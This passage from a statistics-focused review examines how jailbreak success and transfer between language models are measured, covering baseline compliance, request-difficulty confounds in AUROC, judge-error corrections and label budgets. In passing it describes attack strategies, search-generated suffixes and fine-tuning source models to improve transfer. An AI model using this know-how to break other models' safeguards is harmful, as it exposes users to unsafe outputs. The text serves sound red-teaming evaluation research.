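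Xu and colleagues attribute the ratios above 1 to differences in safety training. Prompts written against a strict model may fail on that model but still get past a weaker one. This is plausible for the pairs with Claude as the source, but a target that complied without any jailbreak would produce the same pattern. Qwen3-8B, one of the targets, may be that permissive. It complied with about 32% of bare requests in Li and colleagues' study of refusal styles, though that study used a different list. Sending the bare requests to all three targets would show how much of each transfer rate was due to the attack.

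The survey's concentration index has a similar problem. It sums the squares of each model's share of an attack's total success. For ten models, it ranges from 0.10, when the attack works equally well on all of them, to 1, when it works on only one. Xu and colleagues take low values, such as 0.11 for their best attacks, as a sign that an attack generalizes. But an attack that does nothing would score 0.10, the best possible value, on ten models that each answer 30% of bare requests.

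Calculating the transfer ratio from increases over baseline, instead of raw success rates, corrects the worst of this distortion. The attack replayed from A to B then has a ratio of 0.25 / 0.40, or 0.63, instead of 1.67. The ratio is still unstable when the increase on the source model is close to zero, so it is safer to publish the two increases themselves.

### Easy requests that look like transfer

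Angell and colleagues used a measure that avoids unequal baselines. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies to make 10,329 prompts, then collected ten responses to each prompt from each of the 20 models. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the source model is the average score of its ten responses. The prompt succeeds on the target model if at least one of its ten responses from that model scores 0.5 or higher.

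They then computed the AUROC (another name for the AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROCs for the two directions.

The AUROC compares prompts only with other prompts on the same source and target, so a permissive target does not by itself raise it. Two targets can have the same AUROC even if 70% of the prompts succeed on one and 20% on the other. A uniformly lenient judge on the source doesn't change the AUROC either, because it depends only on the order of the prompts' strengths on the source. Changing the target's baseline affects the AUROC only if it changes which prompts succeed.

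The measure doesn't remove the effect of how difficult each request is. Some of the 313 requests are probably milder than others, and most models will answer the milder ones under almost any strategy, or with none. Prompts built on these requests will be strong on the source and successful on the target, while prompts built on the hardest requests will fail on both. The AUROC will then be high even if the strategies that work on one model are unrelated to those that work on the other.

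The false signal can be large even when no strategy has any effect. Suppose both models answer half of the requests 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whichever strategy the prompt uses, and that their answers are otherwise independent. With one answer per prompt on each model, the AUROC is 0.68. Measuring strength on the source more carefully, by averaging ten answers as in the study, raises the AUROC to about 0.80 because the average separates easy requests from hard ones almost perfectly.

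Angell and colleagues' main finding, that transfer is linked to the similarity of two models' representations, depends on this AUROC. Difficulty that is the same for every model can't explain the link, because it would raise the AUROC for all pairs, but difficulty that only some models share could. For example, two models trained on similar data may represent harmless prompts similarly and also agree on which requests to refuse. They would then have a high AUROC without being vulnerable to the same strategies.

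Angell and colleagues already have the data to test for this. The check is to compare prompts only with others built from the same request, so that difficulty is equal within each comparison:

1. For each request, take the 33 prompts and divide them into those that succeeded on the target and those that failed. Leave out requests for which all 33 had the same result.
2. For every pair of one success and one failure, record whether the successful prompt was stronger on the source, counting a tie as half.
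3. Average over all the pairs from all the requests.

Each request supplies at most 272 pairs (16 successes times 17 failures), so the 313 requests supply at most about 85,000. In the calculation above, the within-request AUROC would be 0.5, as it should be when no strategy has any effect. If the within-request AUROC stays high on the real data, the strategies that work on the source model also tend to work on the target. If it still rises with the similarity of the models, the main finding holds up.

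Even then, the result would not show that the source model contributed anything. The 33 strategies were fixed beforehand and did not depend on the source, so a strategy that works on every model would raise the within-request figure for every pair. To test whether a particular source matters, the researchers could compare how well it predicts the target with how well the other 18 models do on average.

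In a second set of experiments, Angell and colleagues changed the source models. They fine-tuned three of them to imitate the harmless answers of a target from another family, mixing in each model's own refusals so that it kept its safeguards. For one pair, this raised the similarity between source and target from 0.28 to 0.42. They then selected the prompts that were strong on the source and averaged each prompt's best score on the target. This average rose after fine-tuning for all three pairs, whether the cutoff for strength was 0.5 or 0.9.

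The target stays the same, so its baseline can't directly explain the rise, but the selected prompts change with the source. If the source has become more like the target, the selected prompts may include more requests that the target readily complies with, which would raise the average even if no strategy transferred better. Comparing each selected prompt's score on the target with the average score of all 33 prompts for the same request would remove this effect.

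Angell and colleagues also used a search algorithm to write new attack suffixes against the original and fine-tuned source models, and the suffixes from the fine-tuned models transferred better. This is stronger evidence because the suffixes depended on the source model. But they averaged only over prompts that passed a strength threshold on the source, which favors easy requests. Counting every suffix, including those that failed on the source, and subtracting the target's score on the requests alone would show how much the suffixes added.

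## Correcting a comparison for judge error and baseline compliance

Subtracting baseline compliance from the success rate under attack gives the true increase only if the judge counted both correctly. Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct both counts before subtracting, and this may change how the target models rank.

### From the judge's rate to the true rate

The formula of Chouldechova and colleagues for the expected ASR becomes a straight line in the true success rate α once Youden's J replaces TPR − FPR:

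raw rate = FPR + J × α

The raw rate is the judge's uncorrected ASR. Solving for α gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

α = (raw rate − FPR) / J

Subtracting the FPR removes the flags the judge would raise even if the attack never worked. As the true rate goes from 0 to 1, the raw rate goes only from the FPR to the TPR, so dividing by J, the difference between the two, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

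On average, an uncorrected judge overstates the attack success rate when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), understates it when the true rate is above that value, and is correct only when the true rate equals it. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, that value is 75%.

The correction needs a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The set must contain enough successes and non-successes to estimate the TPR and the FPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works when the calibration set's true success rate differs from the experiment's, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Researchers can therefore add extra successes to the set. They can't build it only from answers the judge flagged, because such a set would contain no missed successes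 or correct rejections, and the TPR and FPR estimates would both be 1.

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in speech recordings, applied the correction to Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model. The judge flagged 76.7% of 520 answers under attack as successes. Among 120 answers labeled by a human annotator, the judge caught 86 of the 99 successes (86.9%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 21 non-successes (9.5%). The corrected rate is (0.767 − 0.095) / (0.869 − 0.095), or about 87%, which is ten points above the judge's rate, with an approximate range of 83% to 95%.

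### A comparison that changes order twice

In this invented example, one judge grades two target models, A and B. It has the same error rates as the judge in the earlier example, which graded 80% of the answers from both models correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raw rate under attack | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Corrected rate under attack | 0.60 | 0.50 |
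| Raw baseline | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Corrected baseline | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Corrected increase over baseline | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Under attack, the corrected rate is (0.52 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.60 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for B.

By the raw rates, B looks more exposed. After the correction, A does, because the attack truly succeeds on 60% of requests to A and 50% of requests to B. Subtracting the baselines puts B ahead again, since B answers almost none of the bare requests and the attack adds 45 points there, against 40 on A. (The share of refused requests converted would favor A once more, by 0.50 to 0.47.)

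The increase doesn't depend on the false positive rate. If β is the true baseline, the raw increase is

(FPR + J × α) − (FPR + J × β) = J × (α − β)

The FPR cancels, so the true increase is the raw increase divided by J. For A, that is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40, and for B it is 0.27 / 0.60 = 0.45. The raw increases are too small, but they are in the right order because J is the same for both models. If J were 0.8 on one model and 0.5 on the other, a true increase of 40 points on each would appear as raw increases of 32 and 20 points.

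The FPR cancels only if the attack leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, which is doubtful. Most bare requests get a plain refusal, which is easy to judge, while attacks draw out stories, translations and rambling. Suppose the judge's FPR on B is 0.30 under attack but only 0.10 on answers to bare requests, with the same TPR of 0.90. The corrected baseline is then (0.33 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 0.29, and the increase on B falls from 0.45 to 0.21, about half of A's. At these error rates, an attack that never works but makes the answers harder to judge would show an increase of 20 points. The audio study avoided this mistake by applying its error rates only to answers under the full attack and leaving the other test conditions uncorrected.

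### Starting from the human count

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use the judge's error rates. People label a random sample of the answers, and their count is the starting estimate. The judge has graded every answer, so its verdicts show whether the sample happened to contain more successes than the rest. The estimate then moves by that difference:

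estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1, and a refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Suppose people find successes in 62% of 200 answers from A under attack, and the judge flags 54% of those 200 but 52% of all A's answers. The sample had slightly too many successes, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 62 + (52 − 54) = 60%. In the audio study, people found successes in 82.5% of the labeled answers, and the judge flagged 73.3% of them, against 76.7% overall. If the sample was random, PPI gives about 86%, close to the 87% from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

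PPI requires labels for a random sample of answers from the same model, under the same attack and to the same requests, so its labels are harder to reuse than a calibration set. For example, the judge's rate for B under attack is 10 points above the true rate, but subtracting those 10 points from B's raw baseline would give 0.23 instead of 0.05. However, PPI still works if the attack changes the judge's error rates, provided that people label answers both with and without the attack.

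PPI also works better with a poor judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which divides by J and so magnifies noise when J is small. With PPI++, λ shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate approaches the human count.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 150 small models failed to refuse. It multiplied the raw rates by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. That product equals TPR × α, so it gives 0.456 and 0.450 for A and B under attack, although the true rates are 0.60 and 0.50.

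### Error rates borrowed from another model

Labeling answers from every target is expensive, so researchers may want to estimate the judge's error rates on one model and use them for all. If J is equal across models, this is enough for comparing increases over baseline but not for comparing success rates. In the example, J is 0.60 on both models, but correcting B with A's error rates gives a success rate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73 instead of 0.50, and a baseline of 0.28 instead of 0.05. The increase is still 0.45 because both rates are too high by the same amount.

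Correcting two models with the same judge error rates can't change their order. The correction subtracts the same FPR from both raw rates and divides both by the same J, which widens the gap between them by a factor of 1/J. If the judge's errors put the wrong model ahead, the correction makes that lead larger.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated a judge grading two models whose true accuracies differed by 0.05, with the same correction applied to both. The judge's J was fixed at 0.3 on the first model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 on the second. As the difference in J grew, the shared correction distorted the estimated accuracy gap more. When the difference reached 0.3, the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its confidence interval contained the truth less often. PPI++, with labels from each model, remained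 comparatively stable.

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B (2025) with Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

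| Subject and judge | True | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | Rogan–Gladen, each model's own | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen under one judge and 22 points behind under the other, and neither confidence interval came near zero. The judges had recognized about 75% of Gemma 3's correct solutions and 98% of Qwen's. The 33-point figure comes from dividing a gap of −12.7 points, which already had the wrong sign, by 0.38, Mistral Large's J on Qwen.

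Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be much use. Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3 was only 0.09, and the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, which Fiedler ran with two label budgets, got the direction right but overestimated the gap, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. All four used labels from the same random third of the questions, so the misses may come from one unlucky draw.

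The math results are more worrying because checking J first would not have revealed the problem. Under Gemma 4, J was 0.64 on one model and 0.67 on the other, a difference well within the noise. Yet the shared correction gave an interval of −10.6 to −1.0 points for the difference between the models, which excludes zero even though they were practically tied.

Fiedler's judges graded exam answers. The same algebra applies to jailbreaks, but the error sizes may differ. Nobody has published this comparison for a jailbreak judge on several target models, so it is unknown how often a shared correction would reverse a transfer result.

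### How many labels a comparison takes

Anyone with human labels for a random sample of answers could estimate the success rate from those labels alone, without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than that estimate. A judge that errs equally often in both directions needs a J above about 0.71 when the true success rate is 50%, and above about 0.92 when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

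The next table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the invented example, using the variance formulas of Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The calculation assumes that people label 200 answers for each combination of model and condition, 800 in all, and that the judge grades an unlimited number.

| | True rate | Human count alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
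| A under attack | 60 | ±6.8 | ±9.3 | ±5.5 |
| A, bare requests | 20 | ±5.5 | ±8.8 | ±4.7 |
| B under attack | 50 | ±6.9 | ±8.9 | ±5.5 |
| B, bare requests | 5 | ±3.0 | ±10.4 | ±2.9 |
| Increase on B minus increase on A | 5 | ±11.6 | ±18.8 | ±9.5 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ is moderately better. The correction makes most sense when a suitable calibration set already exists or the judge is very good. On the 596 answers that Gao used to test judges, the HarmBench classifier's J was about 0.81, which is high enough for the correction to make sense at that set's 45% success rate.

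The 800 labels are just enough to show that A is more exposed than B under attack, where the gap is 10 points, but not that the attack adds more on B, where the gap is 5 points and the margin is 9.5. Shrinking that margin to 5 points would take about 2,900 labels with PPI++ and 4,300 without a judge. Assuming that the attack leaves the judge's error rates unchanged would allow the labels with and without the attack to be pooled, which reduces the Rogan–Gladen margin to about 8 points. That gain is small, and in the example above the same assumption made the estimated increase on B wrong by 24 points.

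Uncorrected results don't show this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the error rates the judge has on B, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the one point where the raw rate is correct. The interval for the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

Sending the same requests to both models makes the comparison more precise if the analysis keeps the pairs together. If the judge flags 52% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's on 500 requests, the margin of error on the 8-point gap is about ±6.1 points when the analysis treats the two sets of answers as independent. It falls to about ±4.3 points when the analysis is paired and the verdicts on the two models have a correlation of 0.5. Not every study does this. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study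 of defenses that screen incoming prompts, had three people check some of its judge's labels but compared conditions with unpaired tests.

The bootstrap accounts for all of this at once. Each repetition draws requests at random with replacement, keeping all verdicts on a request together (both models, with and without the attack, and all tries). It then redraws the labeled sample in the same way and recalculates the corrected gap. The middle 95% of the results from several thousand repetitions is the interval. Resampling individual answers instead would treat fifty tries at one request as fifty independent pieces of evidence.

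### When no correction is trustworthy

Any correction based on the judge's verdicts fails when J is close to zero, because the verdicts then contain almost no information about the truth. In that case, Fiedler recommends treating every estimate with caution rather than switching to the method that gives the most favorable result.

Very low success rates are hard to measure even with a decent judge. On B, the raw baseline of 0.33 is barely above the judge's FPR of 0.30. If people labeled 100 non-successes, the FPR would be uncertain by about 9 points, and the corrected baseline could be anything from 0 to about 17%. The same difficulty affects claims that a target is safe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, and tightens the test to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With this judge and 100 labeled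 examples each of successes and non-successes, the raw rate on B would have to be below about 29% to confirm a true rate below 10%. That is less than the judge's FPR, so even a model that never complied would usually fail the test.

Correcting a success rate that counts the best of many tries requires the judge's error rates per request, not per answer. After 100 tries, Granite would falsely flag at least one answer for about 76% of the hardest requests in Biroli's data. J for requests is then at most 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies every error in the raw rate by more than four, so people have to read the flagged answers instead. When an attack uses the judge's score to choose its final answer, the chosen answers are the ones most likely to fool the judge, so the calibration set must come from them and not from the model's answers in general.

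Finally, a corrected rate is only as accurate as the human labels. In Chang and colleagues' study, two authors independently labeled 1,200 answers, and their agreement on what counted as a refusal was only 0.65 (Cohen's kappa) before they discussed their differences. If labelers can't recognize a convincing fake answer, it will count as a success in the corrected rate.

### A procedure, and what the table should report

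1. Write down the claim, the definition of success and the number of tries before running anything.
2. Send the same requests to every model, with and without the attack, using the same settings and number of tries.
3. Choose the judge on a separate set of labeled answers. Feng and colleagues warn that choosing it on the calibration set makes the later test too optimistic.
4. For each model and condition, draw a random sample of answers, including ones the judge did not flag. Have people label them without knowing the model or the judge's verdict.
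5. Calculate the judge's TPR, FPR and J for each model and condition, with intervals. If J is low, or the judge hardly ever uses one of its labels, report the human count alone.
6. Otherwise, estimate each rate with PPI++, subtract the baselines, and bootstrap over requests.
7. If the attack prompts were chosen because they worked on the source model, score the source on new answers.

Chang and colleagues show how to do the last step. They used half of one model's answers to find the tenth of the prompts that broke it most often, then used the other half to measure its failure rate on those prompts. Models from another training run on the same data broke on these prompts about 7% less often than the first model. Using the same answers for both selection and measurement would have made the drop look larger.

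For each target model, the transfer table should report:

- the success rate under attack, the baseline and the increase, both raw and corrected, with intervals and the name of the correction;
- the number of requests, tries, and blocked or empty answers;
- the judge's TPR, FPR and J with and without the attack, and the number of human labels used to estimate them;
- the source model, its success rate on new answers, and whether the attacker reused the text or only the strategy.

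The obvious objection is that few studies can do this much human labeling. Testing three attacks and the bare requests on a source model and five targets makes 24 combinations of model and condition. At 200 labels each, people would have to read 4,800 answers. That is fewer than the 6,642 answers rated for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but the purpose of that study was to audit judges, which is not the purpose of most jailbreak papers.

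Better statistics remove only some of the need for human labels. With the judge in the example, PPI++ needs about a third fewer labels than a plain human count for A under attack, but only 8% fewer for B's baseline. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range taken from the labels. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve, and by up to 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. It adds some bias if the range is wrong. A better judge helps much more. With a J of 0.9, equal error rates in both directions and a true rate of 50%, 200 labels used with PPI++ are as informative as about 1,050 counted without a judge.

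Researchers can also label only what the claim requires. Comparing two attacks on one target doesn't require a baseline, so 400 labels are enough, and showing that an attack works at all may take a few dozen. Researchers with no labels can still report how large a difference in the judge's errors would erase their result. The judge's errors would explain the whole raw gap of 8 points between A and B if its TPR and FPR were both 8 points higher on B. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the TPR alone differed by more than 20 points between the two models, so a ranking based on an 8-point gap needs labels from both.
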